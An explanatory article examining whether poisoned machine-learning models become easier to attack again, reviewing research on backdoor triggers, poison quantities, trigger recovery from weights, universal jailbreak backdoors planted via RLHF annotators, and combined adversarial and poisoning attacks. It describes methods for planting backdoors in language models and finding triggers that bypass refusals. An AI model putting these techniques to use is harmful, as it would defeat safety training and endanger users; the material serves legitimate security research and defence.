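# Do poisoned machine-learning models become more vulnerable to further attacks?

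## What does it mean for a poisoned model to be easier to attack again?

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a machine-learning model learns from, so that the model behaves at least partly as the attacker wishes. Tampering with the training procedure, or with a finished model's internal numbers, is a different kind of attack, but it can do similar damage, and a model corrupted this way is also poisoned in a broad sense. Once in use, a poisoned model faces the same threats as any other model. People may feed it doctored images, write prompts that get around its safety rules, or try to find out whose records it learned from. The question is whether the poisoning makes these attacks easier. If it does, a developer who finds a backdoor in a model also has to worry that the model is more vulnerable to other attacks.

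### How poisoning changes a model

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs examples through the function (such as labeled images, or text whose next word the model has to predict), measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. The procedure can't tell a genuine example from a planted one. A picture of a seven labeled "zero" shifts the weights just as other pictures do, and by more than most because its error is large.

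Developers train large language models in stages. They first pretrain a model on huge quantities of public web text. In post-training, they use smaller, curated datasets to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is the general term for further training of an existing model. Attackers can target each stage, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues point out in their survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), and the volume of data makes it impractical to inspect every sample.

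Poison can make a model worse in general, or it can install a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model behave as the attacker wants when a certain pattern, the trigger, is present and normally otherwise. Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared the two kinds in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, using 8,000 training images of handwritten digits and three simple classifiers. When they gave a fifth of the images random wrong labels, the accuracy of one classifier, a logistic regression, fell from 90.05% to 83.00%. When they instead stamped a small white square in the corner of a fifth of the images and labelled those "zero", its accuracy on clean images barely changed, at 89.80%, but it read 98.8% of stamped test images of other digits as zeros. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the result the attacker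 wants.

So ordinary testing would have caught the wrong labels and missed the backdoor. Testing does not always reveal wrong labels either. A random forest, another of the three classifiers, lost less than one percentage point to them, while the backdoor worked on it every time. These models are small and old-fashioned, but Zhao and colleagues describe a similar weakness in deep neural networks, which have enough capacity to memorise poisoned samples without getting noticeably worse at anything else.

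General degradation has an arithmetic of its own. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained poisoned and clean language models alike in architecture, amount of text and training schedule. They then compared perplexity on clean text, a measure that rises as a model's predictions get worse. For a share ε of poison in the training data, the damage is

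Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1.

In Halder and colleagues' training runs, the damage Δ followed a power law in the amount of poison ε, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, with an exponent that was not a whole number. For smooth cases, they prove that Δ grows with the square of ε, so a tenth of the poison should do about a hundredth of the damage. This is because a fully trained model sits at the bottom of a bowl-shaped error surface. A little poison moves it a distance proportional to ε, and the error rises with the square of that distance. They hypothesize that their training runs differed because the error surface is nearly flat in some directions and training stops before the model has settled in them. For the present question, pairing the poisoned model with a clean twin matters more than the exponent, because the damage can't be measured without the twin.

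### How much poison is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents for a large language model as for a small one. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which for a very large model would be an unmanageable amount of text. The team trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents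 were 0.00016% of the training text.

The same held in fine-tuning. When the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still determined whether the attack worked, so adding clean data is a poor defence.

We can't assume that 250 poisoned documents are enough for any backdoor. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested survival for a harder behaviour, in which an agent (a language model that runs commands on a user's machine) runs a command chosen by the attacker. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the backdoor survived entirely clean post-training in a model with 4 billion parameters. When they reduced the poison to 2,500 documents,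 ten times the number in the earlier study, the backdoor fired on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each, and that figure comes from a single training run.

Larger models can also be easier to poison. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that, in experiments on adapters (small sets of extra weights that users add to an existing model), a base model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion.

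The poisoned documents also have to get into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training corpus. At that rate, getting 250 documents in would take comments on about 190,000 pages. They allow for a range of 100,000 to a million pages and think automated commenting could reach that many. The first attack therefore looks feasible for a determined outsider, at least where a simple backdoor is enough, but this doesn't show whether it would make a second attack easier.

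### The attacks that may follow

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard catalogue of attacks on AI. According to the OECD's summary, it covers poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks on models that make predictions, and adds others, including prompt injection and misuse, for models that generate text or images. Several of these attacks could follow a poisoning.

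The most direct further attack is for someone other than the poisoner to find the backdoor and use it. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2023) explains that in images the change is often barely visible to a person. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of the user's.

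In membership inference, an attacker uses a model's outputs to work out whether a given record was in its training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues give the example of a hospital that trains a cancer-prediction model on its own patients, where anyone who establishes that a person's record was in the data may learn that the person was a patient there and had cancer. Finally, someone may poison the model again, for instance when its developer next fine-tunes it.

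### The argument in premises

The case for expecting trouble is short enough to set out in full.

Premise 1: Poisoning changes what the model has learned.

Premise 2: Some of these changes are ones that a later attack can use.

Conclusion: The later attack gets cheaper.

Premise 1 is hardly in dispute, because a classifier that labels nearly every stamped digit a zero has learned something that an otherwise identical model trained on clean data has not.

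Premise 2 is the weak one, though there are reasons to believe it. Zhao and colleagues describe poison as distorting a classifier's decision boundaries, which separate the inputs it assigns to different classes. If a boundary has moved closer to ordinary images, a smaller change will carry an image across it, so adversarial examples become easier to make. Another reason is that fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can loosen its refusals, so training does sometimes weaken a model in ways nobody intended.

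A good backdoor, however, changes little besides the model's response to its trigger. Souly and colleagues tested their models on phrases similar to the trigger, and the models mostly behaved normally. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents scored within about a point of clean ones on general benchmarks after pretraining, and they produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples when prompts lacked the trigger. A backdoor that changes only the response to one unusual string does not help an attacker who never uses that string.

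Those tests don't settle whether a poisoned model is easier to attack again, because they used ordinary inputs, while a second attacker sends inputs chosen to break the model. Two models can respond the same way to every ordinary request and still differ on a carefully crafted one, so comparing their vulnerability requires attacking both.

Poisoning may open one weakness in a model and close another. Whether the model is easier to attack again depends on the net effect, which may differ from one attack to the next.

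### Compounding

Compounding is the name for that net effect when it favours the attacker: a second attack succeeds more often, or at lower cost, on the poisoned model than on a matched clean model. The matched clean model is one trained in the same way on the same data without the poison. As a formula,

compounding = success rate on the poisoned model − success rate on the matched clean model,

where the attacker has the same access to both models and spends the same effort on each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of jailbreak prompts works 30% of the time on the poisoned model and 22% on the clean one. Compounding is then 8 percentage points. A result of zero means that the poison made no difference to this attack, and a negative result means that it got in the attacker's way.

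If an attack already succeeds 99% of the time on the clean model, poisoning can raise its success rate by at most one percentage point. The attacker's effort is then a better measure than the difference in success rates. An attacker who needs 40 attempts on the clean model and 10 on the poisoned one has gained a good deal, whatever the final success rates are.

Two attacks can pose more risk than one without compounding, which occurs only if the first attack makes the second more likely to succeed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that different kinds of attack on a generative system may occur together in deployment. That alone raises the total risk. In another invented case, an attempt to poison a model succeeds 10% of the time and a later jailbreak succeeds 20% of the time, whether or not the poisoning worked. Both fail with probability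 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 28%, well above either figure alone, even though there is no compounding.

The 28% would stay the same even if there were compounding. Suppose the jailbreak succeeds 50% of the time on a poisoned model and 20% of the time on a clean one. At least one attack succeeds if the poisoning works (10%), or if it fails and the jailbreak works on the clean model (0.9 × 0.2 = 18%), which again totals 28%. Compounding does raise the chance that both attacks succeed, from 2% to 5%, and the jailbreak's overall success rate, from 20% to 23%. Counting the systems that suffered at least one successful attack therefore cannot reveal compounding, however many systems are counted.

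### Comparisons that mislead

The measured effect of poisoning depends on which clean model the poisoned one is compared with, and the wrong one is often the easiest to get. Suppose an attacker slips harmful examples into a company's fine-tuning data, and the finished model is easier to jailbreak than the original. Some of that increase may come from the fine-tuning itself. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), two open language models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, became easier to attack after fine-tuning on only mathematics problems, sentiment labels or code, and easier still when the data also contained harmful samples. Only the second increase is due to the poison, but a comparison with a model that had no fine-tuning would attribute both to it.

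The control also needs to be fine-tuned on the same clean examples as the poisoned model, because the choice of examples can affect safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which harmless examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage to safety, and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) also treats the choice of benign examples as important. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used such a control in *SilentCall*. Their poisoned models' scores on a tool-use benchmark fell by 6 to 8 points, but the unpoisoned control's score fell by a comparable amount, which showed that the fine-tuning caused the drop.

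Even when a poisoned model is closely matched with a clean one, researchers must choose whether the poison replaces clean examples or is added to them. Replacing them gives the poisoned model less clean data than the clean model, while adding to them makes it train for longer. Both designs are acceptable, but either side effect could cause a small difference in attack success rates.

Researchers also compare a poisoned model's behavior with and without its trigger to check that the backdoor works. This comparison can't show whether poisoning makes a second attack easier, because both results come from a poisoned model.

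Comparing a poisoned model with a clean one can be misleading if attackers have more access to one than the other. Hintersdorf and colleagues explain that an attacker who has a model's weights can compute adversarial examples directly and can observe the model's inner workings when testing whether a record was in its training data. Both are harder through a company's online interface. If the poisoned model is a free download and the clean one is available only through such an interface, the poisoned model will look easier to attack even if the poisoning had no effect.

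A poisoned model also makes errors before anyone attacks it again. After training on wrong labels, Khan and Abusaqer's logistic regression misclassified 17% of clean test images, up from about 10%. Counting every wrong answer under a later attack would therefore include mistakes that the poisoning had already caused. A fairer comparison counts only the images that both the clean and poisoned models classified correctly before the later attack.

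### Who poisons, and who profits

A poisoned model may be easier to attack again because the poisoner intended it or as a side effect. Poisoning meant to make a later attack easier is designed weakening. In their fine-tuning experiments, for example, Souly and colleagues trained a language model to refuse harmful requests in general but to comply when a trigger followed them. A side effect is added vulnerability that the poisoner did not aim for. Someone who only wanted a white square to mean "zero" might leave behind a classifier that is also easier to fool with other small changes. Evidence for designed weakening shows that attackers can weaken a model on purpose, but it does not show that poisoning also weakens models in ways nobody planned, which is the worry about poisoned models in general.

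It also matters who makes the second attempt. A poisoner who enters their own trigger, or an ally they gave it to, is finishing the first attack rather than starting another. The formula would give a huge value for compounding here, since the trigger does nothing to a clean model, but that value would only reflect that the backdoor works.

An attacker who didn't poison the model can exploit a weakness the poisoner created on purpose if that weakness isn't limited to a trigger, for example if the poisoning made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests in general. Such an attacker can also exploit a weakness that was a side effect of the poisoning, without ever learning that the model was poisoned. But if the poisoning only installed a narrow backdoor, the attacker benefits only by finding an input that activates it.

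## Can someone who does not know a backdoor's trigger exploit it?

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2021), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, argue that anyone with a copy of a poisoned classifier can control it much as the poisoner does. They reject the common assumption that only the poisoner can exploit a backdoor because nobody else knows the trigger. If that assumption were correct, a narrow backdoor would add nothing to the risk from other attackers.

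Even without experiments, there is reason to doubt that a backdoor's trigger works like a password. A password check rejects a string that is wrong by a single character, but a classifier learns its trigger from examples, just as it learns to recognise cats, including cats it has never seen. A pattern that resembles the trigger may therefore also work, and an attacker who gets a partial response can adjust the pattern and try again. How closely the pattern must match depends on the backdoor. The language models that Souly and colleagues poisoned mostly ignored phrases similar to their trigger.

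### Making a new trigger from the model

Sun and colleagues' method needs the trained classifier and some test images, but neither the training data nor the original trigger. It starts from adversarial examples, but the changes that fool an ordinary classifier are too faint for a person to interpret. The team therefore first makes the classifier harder to fool with a technique called Denoised Smoothing. They add random noise to an image, run it through a program that removes noise, and classify the result. They repeat this many times and combine the answers. Small changes get lost in the noise, so only visible changes to an image can alter the combined answer.

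They then adjust the pixels over 100 steps, in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, to find a visible change that works. When the classifier is poisoned, the altered images contain dense spots of colour that are much less prominent when it is clean. This makes sense, since adding something like the trigger is an easy way to change a poisoned classifier's answer. A person looks at the spots and either makes a square patch from their colours or cuts a square out of the image. The square acts as a new trigger when pasted onto other images.

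The team tried this on six poisoned classifiers of ImageNet photographs. Three told pandas from airplanes, and three sorted images into five classes. The classifiers were poisoned using three published methods. BadNet stamps the trigger on training images and changes their labels, while the hidden-trigger and clean-label methods leave the labels correct, which makes the poison harder to spot. The table gives success rates for the original trigger and for the eight new triggers the team shows for each classifier. The averages are calculated from the individual figures.

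| Poisoning method | Classes | Original trigger | Best new trigger | Average of the eight | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 2 | 91.60% | 98.80% | 88.2% | 64.60% |
| Hidden trigger | 2 | 94.00% | 99.80% | 92.1% | 73.40% |
| Clean label | 2 | 90.00% | 93.80% | 82.0% | 65.80% |
| BadNet | 5 | 72.60% | 89.20% | 75.3% | 65.90% |
| Hidden trigger | 5 | 74.55% | 82.30% | 63.8% | 35.75% |
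| Clean label | 5 | 58.95% | 67.90% | 55.0% | 43.25% |

The best of eight new triggers beat the original on all six classifiers. Picking the best of eight favors the new triggers, and on average they were worse than the original on five of the six classifiers, by 2 to 11 percentage points. But an attacker with a copy of the classifier can test all eight in private and use only the best, so the best result is still a fair measure of what an outsider could achieve.

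The method also worked without coloured spots to guide it. The standard trigger in these experiments was a brightly coloured square, which might have made the task easier, so the team poisoned another panda-and-airplane classifier with a trigger in black and white, the colours of a panda. The altered images then showed no obvious spots, only black regions with oddly straight edges. Squares cut from these images looked nothing like the original trigger, yet they worked on 88.60% and 83.00% of images, compared with 75.80% for the original. The classifier had evidently learned to respond to a broader range of patterns than the exact one the poisoner used.

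The summary in the paper's October 2021 revision is slightly more cautious. It claims "multiple effective alternative triggers", where the earlier version claimed triggers at least as effective as the original trigger, and it explicitly describes the attack as having a human in the loop. The revision also compares the method with earlier attempts to reconstruct triggers and finds it more scalable and efficient. The main claim is still that poisoning a classifier makes it vulnerable to anyone with access to it.

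### Would the same method work on a clean classifier?

High success rates on poisoned classifiers don't show that poisoning made them more vulnerable, because the same patches might fool clean classifiers too. Sun and colleagues tested this by running their method on a clean five-class classifier. In their most prominent example, the classifier misclassified 8.04% of images with one patch applied and 1.84% with a different one. The other six patches they show gave error rates between 0.96% and 2.28%.

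On the poisoned classifiers, the team counted only images that the classifier assigned to the class the poisoner wanted, but on the clean one, which had no such class, they counted every wrong answer. This makes the clean classifier look more vulnerable than it was, because the share of images pushed into any one chosen class can't exceed the share that the classifier gets wrong. The gap of about 81 percentage points between 89.20% and 8.04% is therefore, if anything, too small.

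Poisoned classifiers from TrojAI, a public collection of clean and poisoned classifiers for testing defences, were still easier to attack than clean ones, but by a narrower margin. On each of ten poisoned classifiers, the better of two new triggers worked on 83.5% to 100% of images. Patches also caused errors on 21% to 26% of images for one clean classifier and on 40% to 42% for another.

These experiments were small. The ImageNet classifiers had two or five classes instead of the usual thousand, and the team tested them on 50 or 200 images. In most cases, the team retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Backdooring the five-class BadNet classifier took 1,000 poisoned images, while each class had only 800 clean ones. A backdoor trained on that many poisoned images may well respond to more patterns than one trained on a few.

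An outsider also needs the classifier's weights to compute the altered images, and somebody has to look at the images and choose what to cut out. A company that offers its classifier only through an online interface is therefore much less exposed to this attack. If the model is freely downloadable, anyone can get the weights, and looking through the images takes only an hour or two.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

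A more serious objection is that an outsider may not need the classifier to be poisoned. Researchers have long known that a carefully computed patch can fool almost any ordinary classifier. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that effective patches are much easier to make for a poisoned classifier. Their control experiment supports this only for their own method, which looks for traces of a planted trigger, but an attacker facing a clean classifier would use a method suited to clean classifiers.

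In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 normally trained models and searched them for what they call natural backdoors. A natural backdoor is a fixed change to the input that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer on most inputs, though a person would still classify the changed inputs correctly. The search adjusts the change step by step to push inputs towards the chosen class, with a growing penalty as the change approaches a size limit. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model.

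A patch covering 0.9% of the image made a standard ImageNet classifier give the chosen answer on 93.82% of 50,000 test images. The planted trigger used for comparison, from a different, poisoned model, covered 4.6%. Adding the single word "tomatoes" to film reviews flipped a language model's ratings for 90% of them.

The total of 315 is generous in some cases, because the team counted a change as a backdoor if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same type, and some planted triggers are very large. One type replaces half of a picture with half of another, and the team finds it unsurprising that this works 99.95% of the time. The small patch is stronger evidence, as is the 88.31% average for patches on 20 classifiers of small images.

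Most of these weaknesses seem to come from the training data. The team built natural backdoors using three models and tried them on models with different designs trained on the same dataset, and most still worked more than 70% of the time. An attacker who knows what data a clean model was trained on might therefore be able to prepare a trigger for it without having a copy. Sun and colleagues' method, by contrast, requires the poisoned classifier itself.

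Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, question whether planted and natural triggers differ in kind. They pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels alone. A classifier trained on these pictures tended to label other animals as cats when a hat was added. The training pictures were fairly realistic and correctly labelled, so it is hard to say what a detector should have flagged. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture, even one of a fish, makes a classifier trained on unaltered ImageNet data predict "tennis ball". They conclude that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a feature that was already there without assumptions about what the data should look like.

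This conclusion concerns detection in principle and doesn't make the two equally useful to an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues offer a way to express the difference. Let g(k) be the average score that a model gives to the labelled answer on examples with a certain feature, such as a hat or a red square, when k of its training examples had that feature. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

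or how much one more training example with the feature changes the model's response to it. To measure it, they put a small red square on 1% of the images in a standard dataset, changed the labels of those images, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The models' response to the square rose steadily with the number of stamped images they had seen, while their response to unstamped images stayed flat.

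Khaddaj and colleagues then assume that a planted trigger is the strongest of the features that appear in equally many examples in the dataset. They argue that any stronger feature would make a better trigger than the planted one. If they are right, this helps outsiders as well as defenders, because a search for the pattern with the greatest effect should tend to end up near the planted trigger.

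### What a planted backdoor adds

A planted backdoor has advantages over a natural one for the poisoner, who can decide in advance what the trigger looks like and which answer it produces, and can use it without computing anything from the finished model.

A backdoor helps someone who doesn't know its trigger only if it leaves the model with a trigger that takes less computation to find, is smaller or more reliable, or is of a kind that clean models don't have. There is some evidence for the last of these. WaNet is a type of backdoor triggered by a slight warping of the whole image that is hard to see. When Tao and colleagues searched 20 clean classifiers for warping of this kind, the best they found worked 31.50% of the time on average, where random guessing among ten classes would score 10%. They concluded that natural backdoors of this type don't exist in practice. But when they tested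 their search on models with planted backdoors, it produced effective triggers that mostly resembled the planted ones. So planting a backdoor of this type probably creates a weakness that an outsider can find and that a clean model would not have.

For simple patches, the benefit to outsiders is less clear. A proper test would run the same search with the same budget on a poisoned classifier and a clean version of it, and record the smallest patch that reaches, say, a 90% success rate on each. Sun and colleagues included a clean control, but their search was designed for planted triggers. Tao and colleagues used a search that works on clean models, but they ran it on models from the internet that had no poisoned versions for comparison. Together, the two studies support the claim that poisoning makes a classifier easier to break with a quick and fairly crude method. They don't show that it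 much helps an attacker who is willing to run a good optimiser anyway.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that only the holder of a secret key can use. The poisoner trains the model themselves, so they control much more than some of the data. They can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one, but they can change its answer for any input by altering that input slightly.

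The keyed backdoor also requires a far smaller change to the input than a natural adversarial example does. For an input with d values, a natural adversarial example needs a change of about √d, while the keyed backdoor needs about dᵉ for some small exponent e. With a million values and an illustrative exponent of 0.1, that is roughly 4 instead of 1,000. The keyed backdoor contradicts Sun and colleagues' statement that no backdoor in a poisoned classifier is secret. Their claim holds up better for the common attack they studied, in which a poisoner stamps a fixed pattern on part of the training data.

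### Universal triggers in language models

In language models, the trigger is a string of text instead of a stamped square. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr introduced the universal jailbreak backdoor, a particularly broad attack of this kind. It exploits the part of post-training in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. A malicious annotator writes harmful requests, adds a secret word such as "SUDO" to the end of each, and marks the harmful answer as the better one. After training, the model gives harmful answers to any request with the word, even requests the annotator never wrote, but still refuses harmful requests without it.

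An outsider who discovered the word would have the same power. Guessing looks hopeless, because a string of 15 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 10⁶⁷ combinations. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition that tested whether a clever search could do better. The organisers poisoned five copies of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, each with a different trigger. Participants received the models and, for each one, had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible. A separate model scored the answers, with lower scores for more harmful ones.

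The scores, summed over the five models, were 12.0 with no trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of the twelve teams reached −33.4, about 91% of the way from the first score to the second, and the next best got 84% of the way. One participant found the planted string "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and found another planted string except for its final exclamation mark. Most teams did much worse, and five of the twelve got less than a quarter of the way.

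The two leading teams had help that a real attacker would rarely have. All five models came from the same original, so participants could compare the vectors that represent each token in each copy. Tokens in a trigger appear unusually often in the poisoned training data, which moves their vectors further than those of other tokens. For four of the models, this comparison cut the candidates from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. The organisers concede that an attacker or defender is unlikely to have several differently poisoned copies of one model. They had also poisoned a quarter of the training data to make the backdoors strong. A month before the deadline, they revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

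On one model, two submitted strings produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger did, scoring −7.1 and −6.0 against its −5.2 (lower is more harmful). The stronger string, from the winning team, shared no token with the planted trigger. The team found it by searching for text that made the model's standard refusal less likely. People also find jailbreaks in clean models this way, so the string may have had nothing to do with the backdoor. The organisers' comparison scores, for planted triggers, random strings and no string at all, came from the poisoned models, so they don't show how well the same searches would have worked on a clean copy. The competition showed that outsiders can recover some triggers, but it didn't measure whether a backdoor makes a model more vulnerable to other attacks.

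### Looking for the trigger in the weights

More recent work has searched for triggers with fewer of these advantages. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 poisoned language models from six originals of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and trained a matched clean model for each configuration. They then searched for the triggers using the poisoned models' weights, but without the training data or a clean model for comparison. An outsider who has downloaded a model and knows what behaviour to look for is in roughly the same position.

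Their simplest method worked best. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens, and the planted trigger, in turn to some 150 prompts, then ranked the tokens and the trigger by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was among the top three in 17. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger "pls" overcame refusals on 97% of prompts. The matched clean models showed no comparable outlier.

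An outsider could not simply copy this, because the researchers put the trigger on the list of candidates themselves and inserted each candidate where the trigger had stood in training. This matters little for a one-token trigger, since anyone can try the whole vocabulary in a few positions. That search is simple, though it requires generating millions of answers (24,000 candidates on 150 prompts already make 3.6 million). For a trigger of several tokens, the list of possible candidates soon becomes too long to try.

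Methods that build a string step by step, without a list, never recovered a trigger. Instead, they found generic strings that jailbroke the model. This is a failure for a defender, but it is enough for an attacker who only wants harmful answers. Whether poisoning makes the model more vulnerable to this attack depends on whether such strings are easier to find on the poisoned model, which is a question about jailbreaks in general, not backdoors.

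Outsiders can find some backdoors without searching for the trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to drop its refusals when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden under various names. Mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which the poisoned data had not used as triggers, also activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians as a group. An outsider could come across a backdoor like this by accident much more easily than one triggered by a meaningless string.

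Two other approaches look for the trigger more directly. Language models memorise some of their training text, and Hughes and colleagues describe work by Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) that uses this to extract poisoned examples, including the trigger, from a model's weights. The method assumes that every poisoned prompt starts with the same phrase, so it can't find triggers whose position varies. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, computes a statistic from the fine-tuned weights, without running the model, and ranks the vocabulary by it. One of the trigger's tokens ranks first. This gives an outsider only part of the trigger, but it greatly shortens the search for the rest.

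A poisoner who knows about such a method can prepare for it. When Khilar added his own statistic to the poisoning procedure as a penalty, recovery failed in both test models at every penalty strength, and the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights of all eight models trained this way, but a searcher would need to know which place to trust.

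### The same search in a defender's hands

A model's developer can look for a trigger in every way an outsider can. Sun and colleagues gave five people a set of 50 classifiers and asked which were poisoned. The two who used the team's method were right 94% and 90% of the time. Two others worked from ordinary adversarial examples and scored 66% and 82%, and one who had only maps of the image regions that mattered to the classifier scored 54%. With only five participants, the exact figures deserve little weight. A developer who keeps the weights private can make this check while outsiders can't, and one who publishes them can make it first. A developer who finds a trigger can then retrain the model to ignore it, though this may leave part of the backdoor in place.

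An attacker who finds a string or patch that works doesn't need to know whether it is a planted trigger, a natural backdoor or an ordinary jailbreak. The developer does, because a planted trigger means that someone has tampered with the data or the model, but the string's effect may not be enough to identify it as planted. On one of Hughes and colleagues' poisoned models, a safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the answer from "unsafe" to "safe", so this change did not distinguish the real trigger from random tokens.

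To separate the two, the team measured how strongly the model's tendency to refuse depends jointly on its weights and on the input, a quantity they call σ₁. For each candidate string c they computed the ratio

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c in the prompt / σ₁ without it.

A low ratio means that the string makes the model's processing bypass the refusal mechanism, as a planted trigger does. For most ordinary jailbreak strings, the ratio stayed above 0.80. Discarding strings with such high ratios removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In the leaking model, the ratio for the names of Trump and Obama was between 0.14 and 0.22. An attacker with the weights could compute the same ratio, but would have little reason to do so.

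## Does poisoning make image classifiers easier to fool with small input changes?

An attacker can try adversarial examples without looking for a trigger. These work on clean classifiers too, but a poisoner can deliberately make them easier to produce, for instance so that a smaller change is enough. Ordinary backdoors seem to have a weaker effect of the same kind by accident, although one team concluded from its measurements that they don't.

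### One attacker, two things to change

*A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) treats adversarial examples and poisoning as two ways to make a classifier give a wrong answer. An attacker who wants the wrong diagnosis for one particular photograph of a skin lesion can alter the photograph, or leave it unchanged and alter the classifier. Heavy changes to the photograph make it look suspicious, while heavy changes to the classifier cause mistakes on other photographs, which its owner may notice.

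An attacker who controls both can divide the work between them. In Pang and colleagues' formulation, the attacker chooses an altered image x and altered weights θ that minimise

ℓ(x; θ) + λ·ℓ_f(x) + ν·ℓ_s(θ).

Here ℓ measures how far the classifier is from giving the answer the attacker wants, ℓ_f is the size of the change to the image, and ℓ_s is the share of other images that the classifier now treats differently. The weights λ and ν set how important it is to the attacker to keep ℓ_f and ℓ_s small, respectively. If ν is very large, the attacker leaves the model alone and makes an ordinary adversarial example, while if λ is very large, they leave the image alone and rely on poisoning.

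The team solves this by alternating between updating the image and updating the classifier's weights. They first hold the weights fixed and improve the image with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in the direction that most helps the attack and pulls the image back whenever it gets too far from the original. They then hold the image fixed and retrain the classifier on its normal data plus copies of the altered image labelled with the wrong answer. The process usually converges in fewer than 20 rounds.

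Pang and colleagues tested attacks that change the image, the model or both. They used 1,000 test images from each of four datasets and randomly chose a wrong answer for the attack to aim for with each image. They measured each change on a scale where 1 is what the attack would need if it made only that change. One dataset contains photographs of skin lesions, which the classifier sorts into seven diseases. On this dataset, changing only the image, at 0.2 on the scale, gave the classifier a confidence of about 0.25 in the wrong disease, and changing only the model, also at 0.2, gave about 0.4. With both changes at 0.2, the confidence was above 0.8, more than three times what the same image change achieved alone.

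The joint attack both changes the image and poisons the model, while each of the other attacks does only one, so some improvement was to be expected. The team's measurements of the trade-off between the two are more informative. On traffic signs, changing the image by only 0.05 on this scale removed nearly half of the damage that poisoning alone did to other images.

Pang and colleagues explain this "mutual reinforcement" with geometry. They treat each possible image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and the classifier's decision boundary as a flat surface through that space. The target image lies at a distance h from the boundary. To get the target misclassified through poisoning alone, the attacker has to create a bulge of height h in the boundary, so that the image falls on the other side. Any other image inside the bulge changes class too, so the bulge's volume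 measures the damage to other images.

If the attacker first moves the image a fraction z of the way to the wall, the bulge only has to be (1 − z)h high, and its volume shrinks much faster than its height. The team models the bulge as a cap cut from a sphere in d dimensions. For a shallow cap, the volume is roughly proportional to

h^((d + 1)/2).

Moving the image a tenth of the way to the wall then reduces the bulge's volume by 19% in three dimensions and by about 93% in 50. The team proves that, in their model, the volume always shrinks by a larger proportion than the distance to the wall does. The proof assumes that images are spread evenly inside the bulge and that the wall was originally flat. Neither assumption holds exactly for a real classifier, but the experiments agree with the prediction.

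The geometry also suggests why this attack may do little to help other attackers. The poisoner wants the smallest bulge in the decision boundary that works, at the exact place required for their own image. An attacker who starts from a different image benefits only if the bulge happens to lie in the direction they change it.

In one experiment, the team retrained its poisoned classifiers on adversarial examples, a standard way to make a model more robust. Ordinary PGD attacks on the skin-lesion classifier then succeeded less than 40% of the time, but the poisoner's prepared images still succeeded nearly 80% of the time, with changes a thirtieth of the size. A model can therefore be fairly resistant to other attackers and still fail on the images its poisoner prepared. The team didn't retrain a clean classifier the same way, so the experiment doesn't show whether poisoning had made ordinary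 attacks easier or harder.

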